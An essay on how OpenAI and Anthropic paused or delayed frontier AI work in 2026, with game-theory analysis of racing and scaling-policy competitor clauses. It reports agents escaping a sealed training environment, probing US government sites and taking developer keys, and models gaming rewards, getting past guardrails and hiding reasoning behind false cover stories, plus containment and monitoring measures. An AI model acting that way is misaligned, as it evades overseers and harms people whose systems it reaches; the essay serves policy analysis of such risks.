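OpenAI's two pauses affected its own research, so they cost it something that withholding Model 2 did not cost Anthropic.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes the August pause to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July and to early evidence that Astra, then still in development, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had said on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported that the company was pausing some work and slowing Astra's development. Axios described the August measure as a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. The Associated Press dates OpenAI's first halt to July, straight after the Hugging Face attack, so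 the exact length of the interruption is unclear.

More testing confirmed the worry, and on 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to be placed at that level. The slowdown gave the company time to build the stronger safeguards that level requires before release.

OpenAI paused training a second time on 20 September, after a research agent in a sealed training environment failed to reach a search engine but got through to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, points out that the security upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

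OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It announced this on 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing other incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. One group of agents found developer keys for a Department of Education data service, and another took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. The company also expected to have to pause again in future.

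This condition is capability-gated in a sense, but it is vague. OpenAI did not name the safeguards in that statement, and it alone decided when it was confident. OpenAI says it resumed on 1 October, after an eleven-day pause.

The pause did not affect ChatGPT or the service OpenAI sells to software developers, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the agent had escaped and planned to start a new one with more work on alignment. It had already penalised escapes of this kind in the abandoned run, but the model tried anyway, which suggests that a penalty in training is not enough to prevent them.

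OpenAI then rebuilt its containment so that frontier models train without internet access. According to 日本時事新聞, the job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. A halt took two and a half hours in September and now takes 35 seconds with Control Room, which OpenAI introduced on 9 November, according to the date on its *Safety* news page.

But the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. If detection and review took as long as they did in September, a model could still act for about 18 minutes before anyone tried to stop it. The automatic stop should remove most of that delay if a model escapes to the internet, but only if monitoring detects the escape quickly.

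### What Anthropic held back in November

Anthropic's steps in November 2026 are the best recent test of a voluntary delay because, as far as outsiders know, no accident forced them. Amodei said the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

The step that got the most attention was Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training, in which it learns from a huge body of text and other data. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment work, and may wait longer if it is not satisfied by then.

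Anthropic found that its misuse classifiers were below the standard that more capable models need, so it paused the general release of new frontier models, and pushed back some launches, until the classifiers improve. It also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The pause in releases is a separate measure with no fixed length, although some news reports, including CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), treated Anthropic's response as a six-week delay to a release.

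Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

In the months before the announcement, Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). 北京商报 had reported in September that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability after the summer's incidents, and that it paused inessential training.

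Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's share price can reflect many things, but a rise that large suggests shareholders did not see the delay as a great sacrifice.

Anthropic was also under pressure from former allies. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to call for a ban on AI that builds its own successors. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The company may have acted out of conviction, in response to this criticism, or both.

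Some readers doubted that the training delay was real. One commenter on a forum post that quoted the announcement, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of their training anyway. Another replied that faking such a public claim would be risky because an employee would probably expose it. A third pointed to the transfer of researchers as a real sacrifice. The evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, who according to CyberScoop now have "employee-like access" at Anthropic, may be able to find out whether the delay is real.

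### How much do six weeks achieve?

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and between about an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, reached a much smaller figure. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which would mean that at least 93 percent of the delay has no effect on when those capabilities arrive.

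The estimate comes from the group's computer model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of the work. The forecasters compare when AI would reach dangerous abilities with the delay and without it. The difference is small because they assume Anthropic holds back one training run and continues the rest of its research. During the six weeks, researchers can keep testing ideas with existing models, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they learn. Delaying everything would push the date back by much more.

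Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher than the model's estimate. A larger uncertainty is how much AI progress relies on each new large training run and how much on research between runs. Nobody has yet observed the kind of runaway acceleration in the model. If new runs matter more than the forecasters assume, the delay achieves more.

By the same model, the 14-day wait would slow progress far more than the six-week delay if Anthropic kept it up throughout the acceleration. Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126.

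The wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new frontier model, whereas the training delay happens once. The effect is still modest, since 126 days is only slightly more than two 60-day waits, however many models a company trains along the way. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

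Amodei and the forecasters are measuring different things. A company could lose six weeks of sales from its next model, and perhaps some customers, without much changing when dangerous AI arrives. But if the delay sets Anthropic's research back by only two or three days, the company doesn't fall far behind in the race that worries Amodei.

The forecast's published estimates also don't measure the benefit of the security work Anthropic wanted the time for. If six weeks of work makes the weights much harder to steal, the delay could be well worth it even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later. Anthropic has not said how it will decide in January whether the improvement is enough.

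### What employees told Axios

Six days before Amodei's announcement, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. These sources said both companies had models far more powerful than any they sold, and that in internal tests these models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control.

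The sources gave two main reasons. Models trained by trial and reward get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting past safety guardrails. The most advanced models also show less of their reasoning, and sources said some hide it entirely or write a false "cover story" for the people watching. One researcher said models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", at which point many current safety methods would stop working.

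Employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. They also debated whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies and give outsiders only narrower products for business, science or mathematics. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The spokesperson also mentioned the delay to pretraining, so Anthropic had decided on the delay before the article appeared.

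The article can't show how common the view is, because its two dozen sources are a small share of the people who work at the two companies, and reporters tend to hear from employees who are worried. Amodei's announcement confirms part of the view, since Anthropic had by then stopped releasing new frontier models because its safeguards were not good enough. But he attributed this to filters against misuse, which are a much easier problem than models that nobody can control.

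### Models that came out before their safety reports

Companies have also released models when their own promises gave them reason to wait. The best-known example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google made available on 25 March 2025, about three weeks before publishing its first safety document, a six-page model card. Google called the first version experimental and thought the model card belonged with a fuller release. But the public could already use the model, and Google had signed the Seoul pledge, which includes a promise of public transparency. That August, sixty British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the pledge.

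Other developers released models in 2025 without publishing safety documentation at launch. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a separate safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

When a report came late, outsiders could not check the company's judgement in time to affect its decision. A company can also avoid the duty by choosing a label that it defines itself, such as "experimental" or "not frontier". A late report doesn't mean that the company skipped the tests, and no catastrophe followed any of these releases.

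*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scores 16 companies on eight promises that companies made to the US government in 2023. Wang and colleagues turned the promises into detailed criteria, then looked for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. On the security of model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

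Those zeros are weaker evidence of poor security than they seem, because the method gives credit only for what a company discloses. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it. But secrecy is itself a problem when a company asks people to take its word.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader, covering how good a company's practices are as well as whether it keeps its promises. A panel of independent experts grades companies on 35 indicators. In the December 2025 edition, which covered eight companies, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or worse. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Both assessments also predate the pauses of 2026, for which OpenAI and Anthropic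 would presumably have received some credit.

### Has anyone held back and expected to lose ground?

A company that is ahead can wait without losing much, so its commitment is better tested when keeping it is likely to benefit a rival. Comparing what each developer gave up with what it kept running helps in applying this test.

| Case | What the developer held back | For how long | What continued |
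|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | The larger versions | Almost nine months | Publication of smaller versions |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | General access | About two months | Use by about 50 organisations |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning | About two weeks | Sales of existing models |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool use of its top models | Eleven days | ChatGPT and the developer service |
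| Anthropic, November 2026 | The next pretraining run | At least six weeks | Other research |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | General release of new frontier models | Until misuse filters improve | Sales of existing models |

GPT-2 and Mythos fail this test. OpenAI was not selling anything in 2019, and judging by the Firefox results, Anthropic was well ahead in the ability that worried it.

OpenAI's September pause comes closer. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and thinks a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. But OpenAI had just lost control of an agent for the second time in three months, and lawmakers were pressing the labs to slow down. Continuing with the same containment might have hurt the company more than losing eleven days of training did.

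Anthropic had more freedom to choose in November, so its delay is better evidence of willingness to accept a loss. Amodei writes that the company has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't. Even by Amodei's account, Anthropic was giving up part of a lead. The analyst Axios quoted in August had described the company as "essentially in the lead right now", and a company in that position can lose several weeks and still be first.

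Anthropic has been open about the limits of its willingness to hold back. CyberScoop understood Amodei to mean that the company would not hold back alone while competitors overtook it, and that he hoped the pause would encourage others to call for a larger one. The policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 had already suggested a similar position. TBPN Digest (2026) summarised it as allowing the company to release a model it considers dangerous if competitors have already released comparably risky ones.

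No developer in this record stopped long enough to let a rival overtake it. Amodei could face a harder choice in January. If Anthropic's security and alignment still fall short by then, he will have to either start the training run anyway or extend a delay that no other company has agreed to share.

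## Can one company keep such a commitment while its rivals do not?

A company that extends a delay alone takes a risk, because it doesn't know what its rivals will do. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can show when that risk is worth taking.

Suppose two companies have each finished a model that they can't fully control. Each must choose whether to hold or release its model without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one company under two sets of assumptions. The other company's position is the same.

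| What happens | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 3 | 4 |
| The company releases, its rival holds | 4 | 3 |
| Both release | 1 | 1 |
| The company holds, its rival releases | 0 | 0 |

In the first game, a company does better by releasing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival releases. The rival reasons the same way, so both release and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold doesn't change the result unless the company loses something by breaking it.

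The second game differs in only two numbers. Holding together is now worth 4 and releasing alone only 3, perhaps because the executives believe that an uncontrolled model would eventually hurt their own company too. The best choice now depends on p, the probability that the rival holds:

value of holding = 4p

value of releasing = 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1

Holding is at least as good as releasing when 4p ≥ 2p + 1, where p is the probability the company assigns to its rival holding. The company should therefore hold if p is at least one half.

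The worse it is to be left behind, the more confident a company must be that its rival will hold. If holding alone would bankrupt the company, and that outcome is worth −2, it must be 75 percent sure that its rival will hold too. More rivals also make holding harder. If there are five and they decide independently, each must be about 87 percent likely to hold for there to be an even chance that they all do.

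Some people inside the companies seem to see the problem this way. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together. In the second game, such tools would only have to reassure each company about the others, while in the first they would also have to punish whoever broke the agreement.

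Companies also meet more than once, which helps even in the first game. Suppose each holds for as long as the other does, and always releases after the other has broken ranks. A company that breaks ranks gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. If d is the probability that there will be another round, holding pays when

3 / (1 − d) ≥ 4 + d / (1 − d)

which means that d must be at least one third. That is easily true of ordinary product launches. But a company that expects the first very powerful AI to settle the competition for good has no later rounds to worry about.

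### Racing with more teams and more information

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this winner-takes-all case in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much care to take, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each team's ability is random. Care slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its level of care, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

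A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe AI at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind which team builds safe AI, and if e is 1, it thinks another team's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's ability, with the leader ahead by a gap g. If the leader takes care s, the runner-up can just overtake by taking care s − g. It would then get s − g, compared with (1 − e) × s if it let the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile when

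s − g > (1 − e) × s

or s > g / e. The leader can therefore afford care of at most g / e. With a gap of 0.2 and total enmity, it takes care of only 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity is 0.4, the leader can take care of 0.5, and if it is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe. A lead buys safety in this model, and it buys more when the runner-up minds less about losing.

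Adding teams usually narrows the gap in ability between the best two. If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap is 1/(n + 1) for n teams, which is a third for two teams and a sixth for five. With total enmity, the average chance of disaster rises from about 67 percent with two teams to about 83 percent with five.

The paper's most surprising result is that information about ability makes the race more dangerous. If the teams know nobody's ability, including their own, each team's level of care in the same example is 1/n, where n is the number of teams, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. A team without this information gains little from taking slightly less care, because this changes the result only if the race is very close. Teams that know they are nearly equal in ability take almost no care.

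The result concerns information about ability. Information about how careful a rival is could have the opposite effect, as it does in the second game, where a company holds because it trusts the other to hold. Unfortunately, an inspector who learns how safe a model is will usually learn how capable it is too.

Later work reaches a different result for races that take a long time to win. In *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues modelled developers that copy whichever strategies succeed. When a developer could win soon, those that ignored safety took over. When winning was a distant prospect, developers that matched their rivals' safety behaviour did well, even if unsafe work was hard to detect. This agrees with the repeated game, but it is bad news if AI is about to automate its own research, because a developer could then win soon.

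Both models also assume that taking more care slows a developer down, which isn't always true. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If carelessness often causes such delays, a runner-up gains less by cutting corners, and the leader can take more care with less risk of being overtaken.

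### What a rival does to the value of waiting

The delay formula from earlier, in which waiting t months pays if L × (p0 − p1) > c × t, needs a correction for rivals. Suppose a rival will release an equal system anyway with probability q, and a second release adds no risk to the first. Waiting then lowers the risk only if the rival holds, so the condition becomes

(1 − q) × L × (p0 − p1) > c × t

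In the earlier example, waiting six months was worthwhile if the catastrophe would outweigh 50 years of benefits. That threshold rises to 200 years if the rival is 75 percent likely to release, and to 500 years if it is 90 percent likely.

That makes waiting look worse for the public than it is. If the rival releases an equal system, people get the benefits from the rival and lose little from the first company's delay. The right side of the condition therefore shrinks by the same factor, 1 − q, and the two factors cancel. But the company still loses its customers, so a rival's likely release is a much better reason to go ahead from the company's point of view than from the public's.

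The assumption that a second release adds no risk fits some kinds of misuse. A terrorist needs only one model that will help, so if anyone can already get one, withholding an equally capable model protects almost no one. But the two models' safeguards must also be equally strong, because a second model with weaker filters would add a good deal of risk.

For loss of control the assumption is mostly wrong, because each system can escape or do damage by itself. Suppose the rival certainly releases a system with a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, and the two systems fail independently. If the company releases its own at 2 percent as well, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is

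1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 3.96 percent

If the company waits and lowers its own risk to 1 percent, the total is

1 − 0.98 × 0.99 = 2.98 percent

The work still lowers the risk by 0.98 of a percentage point, almost as much as it would with no rival. Even if delay sacrifices just as much benefit as before, it would be worthwhile if the catastrophe outweighed fifty-one years of benefits instead of fifty. The gain would be smaller if the two systems shared flaws, which is quite possible when companies use similar methods. Still, "they will do it anyway" is a much weaker excuse for releasing a system that might escape than for releasing one that people might misuse.

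### How Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

Under its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready, whatever anyone else did, with only a narrow exception. Williams and Freund describe the exception as covering an "extreme emergency", such as one in which a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it.

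The second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, had a much wider exception than the first. Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then also work to persuade the US government to act. The promise to pause was now conditional in principle, but the condition was in a footnote and many people still thought the promise was binding.

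In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026), Anthropic dropped the promise, citing a collective action problem, in which each company's sensible choice leads to a bad result for all of them. The old policy had aimed to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable, but society faces the combined risk from everyone's models. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

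Anthropic also had a more pressing reason. Karnofsky (2026), who led the change and defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Most people understood the old policy to require Anthropic, at that point, to protect its weights against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. In its announcement, Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

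So Anthropic dropped the promise once it looked as though the company might have to keep it. If the first game is the right description, that is when one would expect a promise to pause alone to fail.

### The three scenarios

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps Version 3.0's appendix on competitors. The appendix sets out three situations in which rivals' behaviour would create a duty for Anthropic. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

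- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will delay development and release as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind, it will match or exceed their protection. It will delay until it can.
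- If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

None of these includes a promise to delay in the most worrying situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. One careless competitor releases Anthropic from the duty to match the others. In the second game, a company should hold once it is half sure of its rival, but Anthropic asks for strong evidence about all its rivals. That could be reasonable if falling behind would be disastrous, but it means the duty will seldom apply.

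Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Companies use powerful models internally for months and never release some of them, so clear evidence of what a competitor will soon build is hard to get.

A company's default safeguards matter most when nobody knows what its competitors are doing. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors fell short. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. With perfect information about competitors, the two rules might lead to much the same decisions. Without any, the old rule required Anthropic to stop, while the new one lets it continue.

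Anthropic has set conditions on citing its rivals as a reason to go ahead. If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic argues partly that others would pose it anyway, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs in its report. In the report, it must also explain the benefits of continuing and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

These rules make the argument more visible, but it can still lead to a bad outcome when every company uses it. Suppose ten companies each have a system with an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that most of the risk comes from the other nine, yet the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10 percent.

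### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

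The check on overall risk is harder to meet for loss of control than for misuse. When the concern is misuse, OpenAI could often argue that a dangerous ability was already available elsewhere. But a system that OpenAI might lose control of would usually add a separate risk, so a rival's recklessness shouldn't be enough to meet the condition. Much depends on how OpenAI interprets "meaningfully".

OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules, so the clause may not survive in its present form.

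Clauses like these can trigger one another. If one reckless release allows a second company to relax its safeguards a little, a third can cite both to justify relaxing its own. Under OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the developer it is reacting to, each relaxation must stop short of the last, which slows this process but doesn't prevent it.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics of the 2026 change saw it mainly as a matter of trust. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the change as abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Some people had chosen to work for Anthropic, or to support it, partly because they believed it would stop in that case. If a company can rewrite a promise as soon as it becomes hard to keep, the promise is only a prediction of what the company will do.

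Karnofsky accepts part of this. He writes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". But he says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. He wanted them to push companies to prepare safeguards in time, to test rules that governments could adopt later, and to build agreement about the risks. METR's original 2023 description also allowed a developer to continue if others were rushing ahead, as long as the developer said openly that its own work was no longer safe.

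He also thinks the old policy distorted people's judgement, because when crossing a threshold would trigger a ruinously expensive duty, everyone in the company had a reason to find that the model had not crossed it. This is a good argument for removing duties that nobody can carry out. It is a less convincing argument for removing the pause, since any rule that can cost a company money creates the same temptation, including the weaker rules in the new policy. Having someone outside the company make the judgement would address that temptation more directly.

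In an earlier post, *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. These ties are a reason to check his arguments carefully, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

The most important disagreement is about what a lone pause would achieve. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. A company that reports high risk but carries on won't get the same reaction. Karnofsky expects that a pause would look like crying wolf, because the evidence of danger may stay ambiguous for a long time, as it did with Anthropic's biology tests.

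He doesn't rule out a pause to sound the alarm if the evidence and political conditions are right. But he doesn't think mistrust is all that keeps rivals from following: "I don’t think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem". If he is right, the second game is the wrong model and promises between companies will have little effect. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were more hopeful.

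Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted most of it. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and then used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. But they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing the kind of reports that Anthropic offered in exchange. They also argue that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should push much harder for regulation.

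The events of November 2026 slightly support Karnofsky's side. Anthropic delayed a training run when no rule required it to, so it was still willing to delay after dropping its promise. But it also chose a length it could accept. The old promise was a very different commitment because it would have lasted until the safeguards were ready, and nobody knows how long that will take.

### The race to the top

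Amodei has another answer to the problem of rivals, which he calls the "race to the top": a company can make careful behaviour an advantage, so that its competitors copy it for their own benefit. He gives hiring as an example. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects with customers and the media.

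In terms of the first game, the race to the top adds a reward for holding. If recruits, customers and public goodwill are worth more than 1 to a company that holds, holding becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, and no agreement is necessary. But the reward has to grow with the temptation to release. A model that could automate most office work would be worth far more than a good reputation among job applicants.

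So far, competition has spread filters and safety documents much more readily than restraint. Within a few months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies later built filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. The policies also influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish safety frameworks. A company could adopt these practices without falling far behind its rivals. Anthropic reports that it put its ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, but doubts this will be true of the next levels.

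A company also has more influence on its rivals when it leads, as Amodei admits, but taking the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that it draws its rivals into both races. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's best practices are far from good enough. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can still influence its rivals from second place, though less strongly.

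Anthropic seems to be speeding up. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that, according to an outside group, the company was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before. If Anthropic's example is supposed to teach the industry to slow down, this acceleration may weaken it, because competitors can see how fast the company is moving as well as read its essays.

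### How long are the leads?

A company can wait about as long as its lead before a rival passes it. By Amodei's figures, that lead is rarely more than a few months over another American company, or six to twelve months over a Chinese one.

Parrack thinks these figures understate America's position. He also puts its research lead at only a few months, but he estimates that America has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. One leading American lab might have 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, so he estimates that the American lab would do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI.

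If that is right, a lead is fairly easy to win back. A lab that is three months ahead and stops for three months loses its lead. If it then works 1.9 times as fast as its rival, it gains 0.9 months on the rival every month and regains its old lead in a little more than three months. Parrack considers a milder measure than stopping, in which labs run their research below full speed and keep selling their products. He concludes that the United States is in a position to do this.

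Chinese labs have stayed close to the frontier despite having much less computing power, so something else must be keeping the American lead small. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* cites the paper's figures for the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, which would reach just 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic blames smuggled chips, the use of American computing power through data centres abroad, and copying. By July 2026 it was warning that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap by training on the answers of American models without permission, according to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

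A leading lab that delays loses less of its lead to followers that learn from its models, because they have less to learn from and will slow down to some extent too. *America First*, a newsletter essay, suggests that American labs could therefore coordinate to slow progress at the frontier without giving up their lead, but calls the idea speculation. It would apply most clearly to models that the leader withholds from the public, since outsiders can't train on those models' answers.

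Theft is the more serious version of the same problem. Parrack writes that if China can steal weights or research secrets, it could erase much or all of the American lead overnight. A lab that spends three months of its lead on security might therefore keep more of that lead than one that spends that time on a better model and then has its weights stolen.

Even on generous assumptions, the leads are short compared with the time safety might need. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well. That is longer than the lead he thinks American companies have. Lifland thinks many years are necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and try to negotiate a slowdown. If China proved determined to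 race, he would resume research as slowly as he could without losing.

### Does it matter who is first?

A company that is three months ahead of its rivals and waits for two is still first, with two more months of safety work. So within a company's lead, it is false that restraint by one company doesn't prevent a dangerous system and only changes who builds it. Anthropic's first scenario relies on this, which is why the duty ends when the lead does.

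Beyond that point, the objection depends on how much being first matters. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that only the winner's AI matters. On that assumption, letting a careless rival win is a disaster, and a careful company should give up some caution to stay ahead. If many companies will end up with powerful systems, however, each system adds its own risk regardless of which comes first, so a careful company lowers the total risk even if it finishes second.

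Being first could still matter in a world of many systems if the leader used its position to defend against the others or to influence the rules. Amodei hopes for both. But nearly every developer can make the same argument, and they can't all be the most careful. A company that believes it is the most careful usually has to judge its rivals' precautions from outside, and it has an incentive to judge its own favorably.

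Rivals also have to be careless enough to justify rushing. Suppose a careful company's system would carry a 1 percent risk if the company waited, but a 4 percent risk if it rushed to stay ahead of a rival whose system carries a 5 percent risk. Rushing lowers the risk from 5 percent to 4 if only the first system matters, but raises the total from about 6 percent to almost 9 if both systems will exist either way.

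Amodei's September plan reflects how little he expects one company to do alone. Anthropic took on embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies. Such evaluators reduce a company's privacy somewhat but do not slow it down much. Amodei wants the other companies in democratic countries to join in common limits on the rate of progress, and he expects some of the necessary cooperation to be legally difficult without help from governments.

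## What would companies and countries have to agree on, and who would check?

Rivals would have to agree on any common limits on the rate of progress, but people who call for "coordination" sometimes mean much less than that. Suleyman told Fortune in September 2026 that coordination "means disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties", as Herrera reported. Disclosure alone doesn't oblige anyone to slow down. An agreement to slow down would also need a shared threshold at which every company must act, a way to verify the disclosures, and consequences for companies that break the agreement.

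Suppose five companies agree not to let a model automate their research until outside experts have accepted a safety case for it. Unless they share a definition of "automate", each may decide that its own model doesn't quite qualify. If they don't disclose what their models can do, the others won't know when one of them has a model that can automate research. If nobody can check compliance, each company has to guess whether the others are complying, and one that guesses they aren't has little reason to comply itself.

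Checks and consequences can partly replace each other. If a breach would earn a company G, inspectors would catch it with probability r, and the penalty is F, then cheating doesn't pay when

r × F > G

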